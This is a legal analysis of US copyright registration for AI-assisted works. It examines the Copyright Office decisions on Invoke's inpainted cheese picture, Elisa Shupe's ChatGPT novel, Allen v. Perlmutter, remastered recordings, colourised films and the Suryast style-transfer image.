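One of Kashtanova's lawyers objected in IPWatchdog's *Recognizing AI-Assisted Art* (2023) that the Office had used the wrong standard by asking whether Kashtanova could predict what Midjourney would create, when *Feist* requires only a "modicum of creativity". But *Feist* sets how much creativity a work needs, and the Office was asking whose creativity the pictures contained. Predictability is still an imperfect test, since a splash of paint may surprise a painter.

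### Thirty-five regions in ten minutes

The Copyright Office applied the same reasoning to the parts of a single picture, *A Single Piece of American Cheese*. Kent Keirsey, Invoke's chief executive, made it on the company's AI image platform. Invoke wanted to find the "floor", the least human involvement that the Office would accept.

Patry describes the process in *Cheese and AI* (2025). Keirsey's prompt asked for fractured glass with faces in the facets, glazed brushstrokes and "spaghetti noodle hair". A second prompt listed things to avoid, such as blur. The system generated three images, and Keirsey put one on a digital canvas and then enlarged the canvas.

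Keirsey changed this base image by inpainting, in which the user marks a region and the system regenerates it while preserving the rest. He decided where to inpaint, wrote prompts for the new material, and chose among the versions the system returned. He did this more than 35 times in ten minutes. Some rounds refined what was already there, while others added a third eye, melting cheese, an upper body and internal organs. Invoke's software stored each accepted region as a separate layer.

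Invoke applied for registration in August 2024, and the Office refused because the picture lacked human authorship. According to *AI-generated image received copyright registration* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025), Invoke then sent a time-lapse video and an explanation of what Keirsey had done. The Office registered the picture on January 30, 2025.

The picture was the same both times, but the video gave the Office new evidence of who had made which choices. An examiner looking only at the finished image could not tell whether Keirsey had put the cheese on top of the head or it had appeared there after a single prompt.

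The Office found enough human authorship in the "selection, arrangement, and coordination of the AI-generated material" (letter quoted in Winshel, 2025, *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork*). It also mentioned Invoke's comparison to a collage. The registration does not cover any regenerated region by itself, which Invoke (2025) says it never claimed, or the base image as the system first produced it. Invoke owns the copyright because Keirsey made the picture as its employee.

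The registration is one agency's decision on one application, though Invoke called it a landmark ruling, and the Office wrote that similar claims would "depend on a case-by-case determination". It suggests that the threshold is low, since both Winshel and Patry thought the final picture differed little from the base image. Registering the picture was not necessarily a mistake, because *Feist* requires very little creativity and putting melting cheese on someone's head is not a routine choice.

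### A novel written with ChatGPT

The Office had applied the same approach to text in 2024. Elisa Shupe, an army veteran, used ChatGPT to write the novel *AI Machinations: Tangled Webs and Typed Words*. She applied to register it in October 2023, and the Office refused. In her appeal, she argued that her disabilities, including cognitive impairments, meant she could finish the book only with ChatGPT's help. The Decoder's *US Copyright Office grants partial copyright for book written with ChatGPT's help* reports that she compared the chatbot to an amputee's prosthesis.

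In April 2024, the Office registered only her "selection, coordination, and arrangement of text generated by artificial intelligence", according to The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works*. A rival may therefore copy individual sentences that ChatGPT wrote, but may not republish the whole novel.

This result is harder to explain than the one for *Zarya*. Hogan Lovells' *Windows into the future* notes that Shupe said she had modified nearly every sentence, and under the Office's own guidance, creative changes to AI material can have copyright. The narrow registration makes sense if Shupe only corrected a word here and there, but if she rewrote whole sentences, she should own the new wording as well. The certificate would not prevent her from claiming it, but she would have to show a court which words were hers.

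Her disability is a good reason to let her use ChatGPT, and the Office allows it, but her disability does not help decide who wrote a particular sentence. Unlike a prosthesis, which carries out its user's movements, ChatGPT can supply a plot twist that its user never thought of.

### Twelve pictures out of a hundred

An illustrator generates 100 pictures of a lighthouse. She picks 12 and arranges them to tell a story in which a storm builds, the lamp fails and a boat gets home. A second person gives the same 100 pictures to a model, asks it to choose 12 and put them in a good order, and publishes the result unchanged. Neither person edits the pictures or adds any text.

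No court has decided such a case, but under the Office's approach a rival could probably copy the following:

| What the rival copies | The illustrator chose | The model chose |
|---|---|---|
| One picture | Yes | Yes |
| Three of the pictures, in a different book | Probably | Yes |
| All 12, in a different order | Probably not, because the selection is hers | Yes |
| All 12, in the same order | No | Yes |
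| The idea of a lighthouse in a storm, with new pictures | Yes | Yes |

There are about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> ways to choose 12 pictures out of 100 and put them in order, so merger is unlikely to be a problem. But this number does not show creativity, since the model had just as many options and so would someone drawing the pictures from a hat. The illustrator has a claim because she used the order to tell a story.

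The second person has no such claim. The Office's 2023 guidance quotes Kaminstein's question about computers, which includes "selection, arrangement" among the elements of authorship that a machine might conceive and execute. A collection can therefore lack an author if a model selected and arranged its contents, just as a picture can if a model generated it.

Many real collections fall between the two. If the illustrator asks a model for the 12 darkest pictures, sorted by brightness, she has chosen a mechanical rule, which involves little or no creativity. If the model suggests 12 and she replaces four to give the story a different ending, she may have a copyright in what she changed. Approving the model's list unchanged would probably not be enough for copyright, for much the same reason the Office gives in *Allen v. Perlmutter* for refusing to treat choosing one output as authorship.

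### Is inpainting really arrangement?

Unlike the illustrator, who arranges finished pictures, Keirsey arranged parts that did not exist until he asked for them. The Office's 2025 report distinguishes this from ordinary prompting. In a passage reproduced by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), the Office describes a user who marks part of a Midjourney picture of a trail through a meadow, changes "trail" to "stream" in the prompt, and gets a new version of that part. The Office says that such tools, unlike prompts alone, can let users "control the selection and placement of individual creative elements".

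ChatGPT Is Eating the World calls this a false distinction, because inpainting also uses prompts. If a user asks for cheese on top of the head and the system puts it there, the position was the user's idea whether or not she marked a region first. The blog's only test would be whether a person had made a minimally creative selection or arrangement, by whatever means.

The criticism is partly right. Marking a region gives the user more control than a prompt does, because the system must put the new material there, whereas it may ignore part of a prompt, as Gemini did with the detailed wood. But this is a difference in degree and will shrink as systems get better at following instructions about where to put things.

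The size of the region also matters. If Keirsey had marked the entire canvas, inpainting would have been no different from generating a new picture. When he added an upper body, the system determined much of its appearance, and he had little choice but to place it below the head. The third eye is a better example of arrangement, because he could have put it almost anywhere or left it out.

If choosing among several versions of an eye is not authorship, doing the same for 35 regions is not authorship merely because it takes longer. Invoke therefore has to base its claim on how the regions fit together.

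The compilation theory could extend copyright too far. Samuelson observes that every human creation is at some level a compilation, and gives the example of a garden as a compilation of plants. Almost any picture can similarly be described as an arrangement of eyes, hair and light. If copyright covered the arrangement of every detail, it would in practice cover the whole picture, including everything the AI system supplied.

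Kaiser and colleagues suggest borrowing a method called dissection, which courts use to separate protected from unprotected elements in infringement cases. A court dissecting Keirsey's picture would credit him with the positions of the third eye and the cheese, and ignore how the system drew them. Invoke would therefore have a much better case against someone who had copied the whole composition than against someone who had copied only the shape of the melting cheese, which is the system's expression.

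The copyright in A Single Piece of American Cheese covers where the cheese is placed but not the cheese itself, which a reader of ChatGPT Is Eating the World found absurd. Copyright treats a collage of old public-domain pictures the same way, protecting only the artist's arrangement of them. The reader is right that Keirsey would have owned the copyright in the cheese if he had painted it himself. But that follows from the human authorship rule, so the Office did not need a special rule for inpainting.

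### What the thin copyright is worth

Thin copyright is most useful against someone who copies an entire work. It lets Shupe stop a pirate from selling copies of her novel, and it lets Kashtanova do the same for the comic. An owner who registers in time can also ask for attorney's fees and statutory damages, which may be enough to deter a pirate.

Copyright in a selection or arrangement is worth less when the parts are valuable on their own. Few people would want a random paragraph from Shupe's novel, but a single picture from *Zarya* could become a poster or an advertisement. Fenwick's *Breaking Dawn* points out that a compilation copyright would apparently not stop others from taking individual AI images, although another right, such as a trademark, might. An illustrator who sells pictures one at a time would therefore gain almost nothing from copyright in their arrangement.

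The answer is less clear for a single inpainted picture. Copying the whole image would take Invoke's arrangement along with the AI material, but a rival could probably avoid infringement by cropping out one region or generating a similar picture with the parts in different places. Courts generally require close copying when a copyright is thin. In *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin*, a dispute over a song, the federal government argued that the selection and arrangement of a few standard musical elements could have at most a thin copyright, which the defendants had not infringed.

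But other people may avoid copying even the parts of a picture that the owner can't protect. The U.S. Copyright Office told the court in *Allen* that a disclaimer can be as brief as "some preexisting material". A magazine editor who wants to reprint part of a picture may not know from that disclaimer which parts are free to use. Paying for a licence or choosing another picture could be cheaper than going to court to find out.

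Keeping the evidence also takes tools and legal counsel. Patry doubts that many artists will have what Invoke had, although Invoke's software now records edits by default. By January 2026, the Office had registered thousands of works made using AI, so applicants evidently think registration is worth the fee. These registrations do not show how well the copyrights would hold up. Winshel expects that to be tested when owners start suing for infringement.

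An artist who wants copyright in more than the arrangement can start with a drawing. Kashtanova did this for a later picture, *Rose Enigma*, by giving an AI system a prompt and a hand-drawn image of a mask and rosebuds. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the Office recognised Kashtanova's authorship of the features of the drawing that remained visible, including the outline of the mask and the shape of the leaves. Kashtanova had to disclaim what the system added, such as the realistic lips and the background lighting, so others may copy those additions but not the mask and leaves that Kashtanova drew.

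## An image from 624 prompts: Allen v. Perlmutter

Jason Allen made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with Midjourney, edited it, and entered it in the 2022 Colorado State Fair, where it won an art prize. The U.S. Copyright Office was willing to register only his edits, a narrow registration like the one Kashtanova got for *Zarya of the Dawn*. Allen wanted copyright in the whole picture, so he turned this down and sued in the federal trial court in Colorado in September 2024. Unlike Thaler, Allen says that he made the main creative contribution himself, through his prompts.

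### How Allen made the picture

The picture shows people in long dresses in an ornate hall, in front of a huge round window. The U.S. Copyright Office's January 2026 brief gives Allen's account of how he made it. He entered text prompts at least 624 times, and each time Midjourney returned a grid of four pictures. He also used its "variations" feature, which generates four more pictures similar in style and composition to one the user has chosen. Once he had a picture he found acceptable, he enlarged it with Midjourney's software, corrected flaws and adjusted details in Photoshop, and enlarged it again with Gigapixel AI.

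Fortune (2023) reported about 900 iterations over 80 hours, a count that may include variations and edits as well as prompts. Even with only 624 prompts, Midjourney generated at least 2,496 pictures for Allen.

Allen would not show the Office his prompts. He said that revealing them could be like explaining a magic trick, which seems less impressive once people know how it works. Instead, he listed the kinds of instruction he had given, such as the subject, type of scene, tone, colour, composition, and style or era. By withholding the prompts, he gave up his best evidence, because they would have shown which details he had asked for.

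### The refusal and the lawsuit

Allen's application named him as the only author and did not mention AI. The examiner learned from press coverage that he had used Midjourney. According to the law firm Munck Wilson, the Office then asked Allen's lawyer whether the picture was Allen's intellectual labour, with Midjourney "serving as a mere assisting instrument", or whether Midjourney had conceived and executed it.

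The examiner saw the picture before and after the edits and accepted that Allen had added "new creative authorship". The Office offered to register that part if he disclaimed the rest in a brief statement. Allen declined, and the Office refused the application. It refused twice more in 2023, when he asked for reconsideration.

The disclaimer would have left Allen without copyright in most of what made the picture valuable. The Office points out that the people, poses, composition and lighting are nearly identical in the Midjourney output and the final version, so anyone could have copied them. Even his rights in the edits were uncertain. The examiner had accepted them, but in its final decision the Office said only that he could file a new application and explain why the edits were creative enough.

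Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reports that Allen's first lawyer tried to leave the case because Allen could not pay all his bills, and that Allen then hired the lawyer who represents Thaler. Allen asked Judge William Martinez for judgment without a trial in August 2025, and the government asked for the same in January 2026. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) still described the case as pending on May 28, 2026.

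Martinez is reviewing an agency's decision, which limits what he can do. He considers only the evidence that the Office had, so he cannot read the prompts. He has to accept the Office's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them, but he decides for himself what the Copyright Act means by "author". The government says that if Allen wins, Martinez could order the Office to reconsider the application but not to register the picture.

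A ruling for either side could therefore be narrow. Allen might lose because he did not prove what he had contributed. If he wins, the Office might only have to examine the facts of his case more closely, as IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) notes.

### Prompts as ideas

The government mainly argues that Allen's prompts conveyed ideas, which copyright does not protect. It gives the example of a user who requests a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The result may be a recognisable imitation, but the system supplies the rhymes, words and structure. Similarly, a request for "Renaissance art" specifies a style but not how a particular picture will look.

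This is convincing for genre and tone, but Allen also listed colour and composition. "A dramatic composition" is an idea, while "three women seen from behind, the middle one in white, below a round window" describes an arrangement. Arranging Oscar Wilde for a photograph was part of what made Sarony an author. We do not know which kind of instruction Allen wrote. The Copyright Office notes that he never claimed to have specified the number of people, the colours of their dresses, the background or the position of the light.

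The government also relies on Midjourney's user guide. The guide recommends short, simple prompts and warns that a user who asks for a party with "no cake" will probably get a cake. It adds that Midjourney will randomise anything the user leaves out. In one example in the record, someone asked for a picture of a happy white bunny with low ears and got four bunnies, several with high ears, one with an ear missing and at least one that looked unhappy.

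In another example, the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve different pictures. All showed a green ceramic owl pitcher, but the shape, the shade of green and the colour of the eyes varied. The government argues that if one prompt can produce such different pictures, the person who wrote it cannot have turned the idea into expression.

The owl pitchers are good evidence about three-word prompts, but Allen's prompts were probably longer. Variation between outputs does not rule out authorship either, since a painter who throws paint at twelve canvases is the author of all twelve different paintings. A user who fixes the seed, on the other hand, may get nearly the same owl every time without having chosen the colour of its eyes.

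A better experiment would test which features depend on the user's words. Suppose an artist asks for three women seen from behind in a hall, with the middle one raising her left hand. She runs the prompt twelve times with different random noise, then deletes the words about the hand and runs it twelve more times. The results might be as follows:

| Feature | Full prompt | Without the words about the hand | Probable source |
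|---|---|---|---|
| The middle woman raises her left hand | 11 of 12 pictures | None | The artist |
| Gold columns, which the artist never mentioned | All 12 | All 12 | The system |
| The folds in the dresses | Different each time | Different each time | The system |

These numbers are invented, and no court has used this method. But it would give a court a better basis than a general impression for judging how much control prompts allow. It also fits the foreseeability test that Kaiser and colleagues proposed.

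The experiment cannot separate ideas from expression. A raised hand on its own is an idea, and anyone may paint one. If the artist had specified 40 details that worked together and most of them appeared in the picture, she would have a reasonable claim to an original arrangement, even though the system drew every part.

### What 624 attempts prove

Allen emphasises that he revised his prompts hundreds of times. The government responds by citing *Feist*, *Bridgeman* and *Meshwerks*, in which courts denied copyright to work that had taken considerable effort. It also quotes *Mannion*, which Allen himself cites, where Kaplan wrote that protection comes from a work's features, not the effort behind it. If Allen is arguing that 624 attempts should earn him a copyright, his argument fails under these cases.

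But Allen also argues that his revisions were creative decisions that brought the picture closer to what he had in mind. The cases on effort do not refute this argument. Meshwerks lost because its modellers' decisions made the models look more like Toyotas.

The government's better answer is that Allen needed so many attempts because he had little control over the result and had to keep trying until Midjourney happened to produce something he liked. This is plausible, but repeated attempts are weak evidence on either side. A wildlife photographer may take 600 pictures of a bear because she cannot control it, and she still owns the copyright in the one she keeps. However, she framed every picture, while Allen has not shown what he decided about any of his.

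### Clients and commissioned artists

The Office compares a prompt to "instructions to a commissioned artist". An art collector may give a painter general directions, reject several attempts and accept the next one, but the painter is still the author. The government cites two appeals court decisions that treated clients this way:

- In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a woman had told programmers what tasks her company's software should perform and how it should sort data. She did none of the coding, and the court held that she was not an author.
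- In *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes* (1990), a builder had given a designer a thumbnail sketch of the floor plan he wanted and had approved the finished drawings. The court held that he had contributed only ideas.

In both cases, another person had done the creative work and could own the result, whereas if Allen is not the author of the Midjourney output, nobody is. Motoarcă, in *AI, Copyright, and Pseudo Art*, concludes that under existing authorship law, the AI would have the best claim to such works if anyone did. The comparison with a painter points to the same answer, but *Thaler* rules out a machine as author. Motoarcă would also leave these works in the public domain for now, for policy reasons.

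The result is less comfortable when there is no other author, but the client's instructions are no more creative. They contain the same ideas whether a painter or a machine carries them out. In *Torah Soft*, neither the user nor the program's owner had a copyright in the grids.

People can be authors without doing the physical work. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), a man had assembled several maps and asked a printing firm to combine them. The Third Circuit held that he could be the author because he had directed the work in specific detail and the printers only had to transcribe it. Like the Southco employee who assigned a part number, the printers had no creative decisions to make, so what was original in the map could still be his.

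*Andrien* also helps assess one of Allen's arguments about the Oscar Wilde case. Allen cites a law review article by Christine Haight Farley for the claim that Sarony relied on assistants to stage the scene and operate the camera. The Copyright Office calls this irrelevant because the Supreme Court did not consider it. That is fair as to what the case decided, but Allen's point is that someone can be an author by directing others. Under *Andrien*, this depends on how much the directions left for the assistants to decide. Midjourney's guide suggests that Allen's prompts left a great deal open.

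The government overstates its position slightly when it says that an author must "conceive and execute" the expression. The wording comes from a question Kaminstein raised about computers in 1965, and Allen accuses the Office of turning Kaminstein's "musings" into a legal requirement. The government accepts that poets don't have to run the printing press. The requirement is sound if "execute" includes having someone else carry out instructions that determine the expression.

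### Midjourney and the camera

Allen also compares Midjourney to a camera. Mondaq quotes his argument that nobody would dispute a photographer's authorship, even though the camera literally captures and develops the photograph. According to IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), he calls unforeseen results "a cornerstone of copyrightable works and the creative process" in his motion. He accuses the Office of a double standard for accepting luck in photographs but expecting AI users to control the details.

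The government agrees that someone who uses a machine can still be an author, but replies that a photographer's copyright covers only what the photographer contributed. Allen had cited *Harney v. Sony Pictures* (2013) to show that a lucky photograph can have copyright. The photograph in that case showed a father carrying his daughter piggyback in front of a church. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the copyright did not cover the pose, the clothes, the things the pair were carrying, or the church against a bright blue sky. The judges also said the case did not involve an unusual moment captured by luck.

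Even if Allen's comparison is right, it supports a narrower copyright than he wants. The photographer in Harney had no copyright in the church, because he had not created it. By the same reasoning, Allen would have no copyright in any faces, dresses or columns that Midjourney supplied. He could claim only the features he had chosen, and would still have to disclaim the rest.

Cameras and image generators also respond differently to their users. A photographer who steps to the left sees a nearby tree move to the right in the viewfinder before she takes the picture. Even with a phone that sets the focus and exposure automatically, she decides where to point it. Someone who changes a word in a Midjourney prompt may get a new background, new people and new lighting, and cannot see the result in advance.

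Allen's complaint about a double standard is stronger if we compare him with photographers who decided very little. One court found some originality even in the *Tiger King* tripod video, and Allen probably made more decisions than its operator. The law professor Edward Lee filed a brief supporting Allen, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*.

But courts could remove this inconsistency by protecting fewer photographs instead of more AI pictures. Szynol criticized the *Tiger King* ruling for leaving *Feist* with very little effect, which is hardly a reason to extend the same leniency to prompts. The proposal by Kaiser and colleagues would do that, and would help Allen only if he could connect particular instructions to particular features of the picture.

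### Accident and choice

Allen argues that an artist can adopt a result entirely outside their control. He relies on Judge Frank's remark in *Alfred Bell* about a copyist whose hand slips at a clap of thunder. The government replies that the remark was unnecessary to the decision and applies only to a copyist's own slips, not to what someone or something else has made.

This is the better reading of *Alfred Bell*. The government compares Allen to the builder who approved another person's drawings, and to the artist in *Kelley v. Chicago Park District*, who planted a wildflower garden. The artist had chosen the plants, but the Seventh Circuit denied copyright in the garden because its form came from nature.

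Allen concedes in his motion that choosing one shell on a beach may not make someone "the owner of that individual shell". The Office's 2025 report takes a similar view of outputs. The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence* says the report calls a claim based on accepting an output "authorship by adoption", and roughly equates this with claiming copyright in something one has found. Someone who arranges 50 shells may own a copyright in the arrangement, but Allen did not submit a collection.

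By a rough calculation, picking one picture from 2,496 conveys less information than answering twelve yes-or-no questions, because each answer can halve the number of pictures left. A colour picture can consist of millions of numbers, so Allen's choice of a favourite cannot account for most of what is in it, however much taste he showed.

The calculation changes if each choice affects the next set of pictures. Suppose a user picks one of four pictures, asks for variations, and repeats this 100 times. There are then about 10<sup>60</sup> possible series of choices, and the user can steer the picture far from where it started.

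Someone could make all 100 choices by rolling dice, so the number does not prove that the result is the user's expression. But a user who kept every version and could explain why the figures gradually moved closer together would have a much better claim than someone who only liked the last picture. Allen used variations, but the government's account does not show that he guided the picture through many such rounds.

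### How much of the older rule carries over

Allen argued that nobody could call his picture "garden variety" because it had won a state art competition. He also accused the Copyright Office of treating it as less original than a telephone directory. The Office replied in a footnote that it never found the picture, or even the unedited Midjourney output, insufficiently creative. It had looked at how the picture was made, not at whether it was original enough.

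This footnote distinguishes Allen's case from the earlier ones. Rural's listings contained no creativity, and the judges in *Bridgeman* and *Meshwerks* found nothing original once they set aside what came from the paintings and the cars. Allen's picture does not copy a particular earlier picture, so setting aside copied material would remove almost nothing.

Two parts of the older rule still apply: effort does not earn copyright, and a claimant owns only the expression that came from him or her. The second part also weakens Allen's reliance on the low standard in *Feist*. He argues in his motion that "at least some" of the picture reflects his creative decisions. If so, he may have a copyright in that part, but he asked the Office to register the whole picture.

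The older cases do not show which parts of the image came from Allen, so the government needs the cases about clients and the evidence about Midjourney to establish that. Its quotation from *Meshwerks* about judging "only the final product, not the process" could even help Allen, since the final product is plainly creative and the Office refused registration because of the process.

The government can avoid this contradiction by judging creativity from the product but authorship from the process, as a court could when faced with the two identical dragon files. *Meshwerks* doesn't require Martinez to ignore who made which choices.

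Some reasons for denying copyright to exact copies are also weaker here. Unlike a museum's copyright in a photograph of an old painting, a copyright in Allen's picture would not give anyone control over an existing public-domain picture. Posner's problem with the two copies of the *Mona Lisa* hardly arises either. Two people who use Midjourney separately are unlikely to produce the same detailed scene, so a close match would be better evidence of copying.

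The cases on lists and scans defeat Allen's argument that his effort entitles him to copyright, but they do not decide whether writing prompts can make someone an author. The Office is probably right to refuse to register the whole picture on this record, mainly because Allen did not show that his instructions determined its details. If he had produced a prompt describing the figures, their positions, the window and the light, those cases would not have defeated a claim to that arrangement.

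### Systems that edit on instruction

In January 2025, the Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control with "current generally available technology". A year later, it told Martinez in a footnote that Allen's case does not concern newer models, released in early 2025, that let people edit a picture step by step in plain English. The Office wrote that Allen's first 623 prompts had no apparent influence on how Midjourney processed the last one. At each stage, he could only accept a whole picture or reject it and try again.

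That description is not quite right even for Allen's version of Midjourney, since the variations feature kept the style and composition of a picture he had chosen. It is clearly out of date for the newer models. A user can ask for the middle woman's dress to be white, get back much the same picture with a white dress, and then change the window while keeping the dress white. The 2025 report, in a passage quoted by The Illusion of More, says that a user who keeps revising a prompt still shows only "acceptance of the AI system's interpretation". This describes repeated attempts from scratch much better than a series of edits to one picture.

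Suppose a user starts with the prompt "a castle at night" and then makes 40 changes. She moves the moon behind the tower, replaces the flag with a bedsheet, and puts a single lit window next to it to suggest that someone has just escaped. Her claim would resemble Keirsey's claim to *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, though she described each change in words instead of marking a region. She could probably own the arrangement, but not the stonework or clouds that the system supplied. The conclusion about prompts is therefore unreliable for someone who edits images like this with a 2026 system.

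It still holds for the user who types "a castle at night" and stops, because only the control she used counts, even if the system offered more. A better system may produce a more beautiful castle and include everything she asked for, but she has still chosen only a castle and the time of day.

Two of the Office's arguments also conflict when applied to better systems. If users are not authors because Midjourney's results are unpredictable, they should become authors as systems follow instructions more accurately. But if a prompt is like an instruction to a commissioned artist, accuracy should make little difference, because clients do not become authors when an illustrator draws what they asked for.

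The comparison with clients is more useful if it focuses on what the client specified. A client who asks for a castle has contributed an idea, while one who specifies the expression in enough detail can be an author under *Andrien*. Many users will fall between the two and can claim only the features they specified. The Office already took this approach to *Rose Enigma* when it recognised the parts of Kashtanova's drawing that remained visible in the output. It is hard to see why a detailed arrangement should count if a user draws it but not if the user describes it in words and the system reproduces it just as faithfully.

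A drawing is easier to use as evidence, because an examiner can put it next to the output. A saved editing session can serve the same purpose if it records each instruction and the picture before and after it. Someone who wants to register the castle would have to show the Office that record, and Allen was unwilling to show his prompts.

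## Existing pictures and recordings altered by software: Suryast and ABS v. CBS

Allen started with words, but many people give software an existing photograph, film or recording and ask for a clearer or different version. Their outputs are closer to the scans in *Bridgeman* and *Meshwerks*, because a court can compare the result with the original to see what changed. The court still has to decide whether the change is creative and whether a person made it.

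### Remastered records

Remastering means preparing an old recording for a new format, usually with clearer sound. In 2015, ABS Entertainment and other record companies sued the broadcaster CBS for playing remastered versions of their songs by Al Green, the Everly Brothers and others. Although the companies had ordered the remasters themselves, they argued that the engineers had added nothing original, while CBS argued that the engineers had created new works.

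CBS took this position because federal law did not cover recordings made before February 15, 1972, which were governed by state law. For later recordings, federal law let radio stations broadcast without paying the recording's owner and stream for a set fee, which CBS had paid. If each remaster was a new work made after 1972, CBS could argue that it owed the companies nothing more.

The trial judge ruled for CBS. Loeb & Loeb's *ABS Entertainment, Inc. v. CBS Corp* (2016) reports that CBS relied on an engineer who said that remastering follows the engineer's "personal aesthetic" and that two engineers would produce noticeably different results.

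The Ninth Circuit reversed the ruling. In *ABS Entertainment v. CBS Corporation*, Judge Linn (2018) held that a remaster has its own copyright only if its "essential character and identity" reflect enough new authorship to distinguish it from the original. In his example, an engineer who removes clicks and noise from Tony Bennett's "I Left My Heart in San Francisco" and slightly changes the volume may make it sound brighter, but it is still the same recording.

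Linn also set out a presumption that a remaster is probably just a copy if the engineer has not added, removed, reordered or remixed any sounds. The person claiming copyright may prove otherwise. Linn relied on *Meshwerks* to hold that a change of medium is not creative in itself and that an intention to copy is evidence of a copy.

CBS's expert had measured differences in timbre, balance and loudness, and counted even one decibel as a difference. The companies' expert replied that listeners would barely notice one decibel and could adjust the sound on their own equipment. This answers the point about loudness well, but does not explain why two engineers' versions would sound noticeably different. In the disputes over car and coin prices, the fact that people could disagree in this way was a sign of creative judgement.

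Linn answered that these changes improved the sound quality without changing the recording's character. His answer is convincing where the engineers only wanted the old songs to sound good on a CD. An engineer who deliberately made a cheerful song sound bleak would have a better claim, even without adding a note.

Taken literally, the "essential character" test also requires more than *Feist* does. Someone who adds a short trumpet solo to Bennett's recording has contributed something creative, even though listeners would still recognise the recording. Linn's presumption deals with this case better than his general test, because the presumption does not apply when someone adds new sounds.

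The court also worried that a copyright in the remaster would interfere with the rights in the original. The remaster might be the only digital version, and its owner could threaten anyone who had a licence to sample the original. Posner had a similar concern about two copies of the *Mona Lisa*.

Linn contrasted the remasters with the film soundtrack in *Maljack v. UAV* (1997). The restorers had remixed that soundtrack into stereo, resequenced it and added new sounds. Nova Southeastern University's *No More Old Wine in New Bottles* gives another clear example of a new recording, a club remix that rearranges and extends the verses and choruses.

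Software can now separate a finished recording into voices and instruments. An engineer who uses it to bring the guitar forward and remove the strings is remixing, so Linn's presumption would not apply. But if the software sets the new balance, the recording may change without any person making a creative choice. *ABS* did not involve this problem because human engineers made all the changes.

The Ninth Circuit did not say that remasters can never have copyright, and it sent the case back to the trial court.

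### Colour in black-and-white films

Removing noise brings out what is already in a recording, but colouring a black-and-white film requires someone to choose colours that the film does not show. In 1985 and 1986, companies asked the Copyright Office to register computer-coloured versions of ten films and a television programme. The Office asked for public comments and received 46, many of which were simply complaints that coloured films were ugly.

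The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration for Colorized Versions of Black and White Motion Pictures* (1987) describes how the companies coloured films. They copied the film to videotape, divided it into scenes and made a colour plan for each scene. An artist coloured key frames by hand on a graphics tablet, and a computer coloured the frames in between, adjusting for changes in brightness. People then reviewed each scene and made corrections.

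The Office decided to register some of these versions, but called its decision "a close, narrow one". To qualify, a person must make numerous colour selections from a large range, and the colours must change the film's overall appearance by more than a trivial amount. Colouring a few frames or improving the colour of a film already in colour is not enough. The copyright covers only the choice of colours. If the original film is in the public domain, anyone else may colour it differently.

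The Office relied on the companies' statements that a typical film used as many as 4,000 selected colours. It disregarded the arrangement of the colours, because the original film determined where each one went.

Some people asked whether the copyright should cover only the frames the artist had coloured by hand, but the Office did not limit it to those frames. That makes sense if the computer only applied the artist's choice of a green dress to the rest of the scene. The printers in *Andrien* similarly followed another person's detailed directions for a map.

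The U.S. Copyright Office added that it might reconsider its 1987 decision if computers took a larger part in choosing the colours. Two of the six letters it received about a later proposal objected to the decision, but the Office kept it. A program that colours a whole film without instructions goes well beyond what the Office accepted in 1987. Under the Office's reasoning, those colours would probably have no copyright.

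### A sunset in the style of Van Gogh

In December 2021, Ankit Sahni applied to register *Suryast*, a version of his own sunset photograph in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. He named an AI program called RAGHAV as co-author. After the Office refused the application, he asked to be listed as the only author.

RAGHAV uses a method called style transfer. According to Sahni, its neural network was trained first to recognise images, using 14 million of them, and then to apply the style of one picture to the content of another. Sahni gave the program his photograph, a copy of *The Starry Night* and a number that set how strongly to apply the style. He did not disclose the number or say that he had edited the result.

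The U.S. Copyright Office's Review Board gave its final refusal in December 2023, in *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register SURYAST* (2023). The Board treated Sahni's photograph as a separate work because he had fixed it before making *Suryast*, so it looked only at what was new. It called the combination of inputs an idea, namely an altered version of his photograph in the style of *The Starry Night*. It considered the choice of a single number too trivial for copyright, and compared it to improving a photograph's colour or removing noise.

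Sahni had argued that the photograph was an early stage of *Suryast*, like a painter's sketch. The Board disagreed, but told him he could apply to register the photograph by itself.

The Board had good evidence that Sahni did not control the brushwork and colours. It noted his statement elsewhere that "Raghav chooses and creates the brush strokes and colour palette". But it also said that he did not control where the sunset, clouds and building would appear, or whether they would appear at all. This is hard to reconcile with its description of RAGHAV as a program that keeps the content of the base image. Sahni chose the framing when he took the photograph, and he said that the sky fills the upper two-thirds of *Suryast* as a result.

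### Suing over the agency's procedure

On May 8, 2026, Sahni's company, Suryast U.S. Enterprises, sued the Copyright Office in the federal trial court for central California. In the complaint, quoted in PetaPixel's *Artist Sues Copyright Office Over its Refusal to Register His AI-Enhanced Photo* (2026), the company says that the photograph established "the baseline creative elements of the work", including the building, the sunset, the large area of sky and their relative positions.

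Like Allen, Sahni relies on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary, capricious or contrary to law. This allows an applicant to challenge a refusal without waiting for someone to infringe the copyright. According to IP & Media Law Updates, Sahni alleges in his complaint that the Office applied a blanket rule against AI instead of considering the facts of his case. He could win on that point without the court deciding that he is the author of *Suryast*, but, as in Allen's case, the court might only send the application back to the Office.

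The accusation looks weak. The Board discussed each of Sahni's three inputs, and the Office had already registered about 100 works in 2023 that contained AI material the applicants had disclaimed. Sahni's better argument is that the Board misunderstood the law on human work that remains visible in an output. The Office took a more generous position on such work in 2025.

The case appears to be pending, with no reported ruling as of early December 2026.

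### Human work that remains visible

The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in its January 2025 report that people have copyright in their own "works of authorship that are perceptible in AI-generated outputs". As an example, it cited its registration of *Rose Enigma*, which Kashtanova had made from a drawing using the image generator Stable Diffusion.

The Copyright Alliance reports that, besides the mask's outline and the leaves, the Office could still see the drawing's arrangement of stems and rosebuds, and the position of the nose, mouth and cheekbones relative to the mask.

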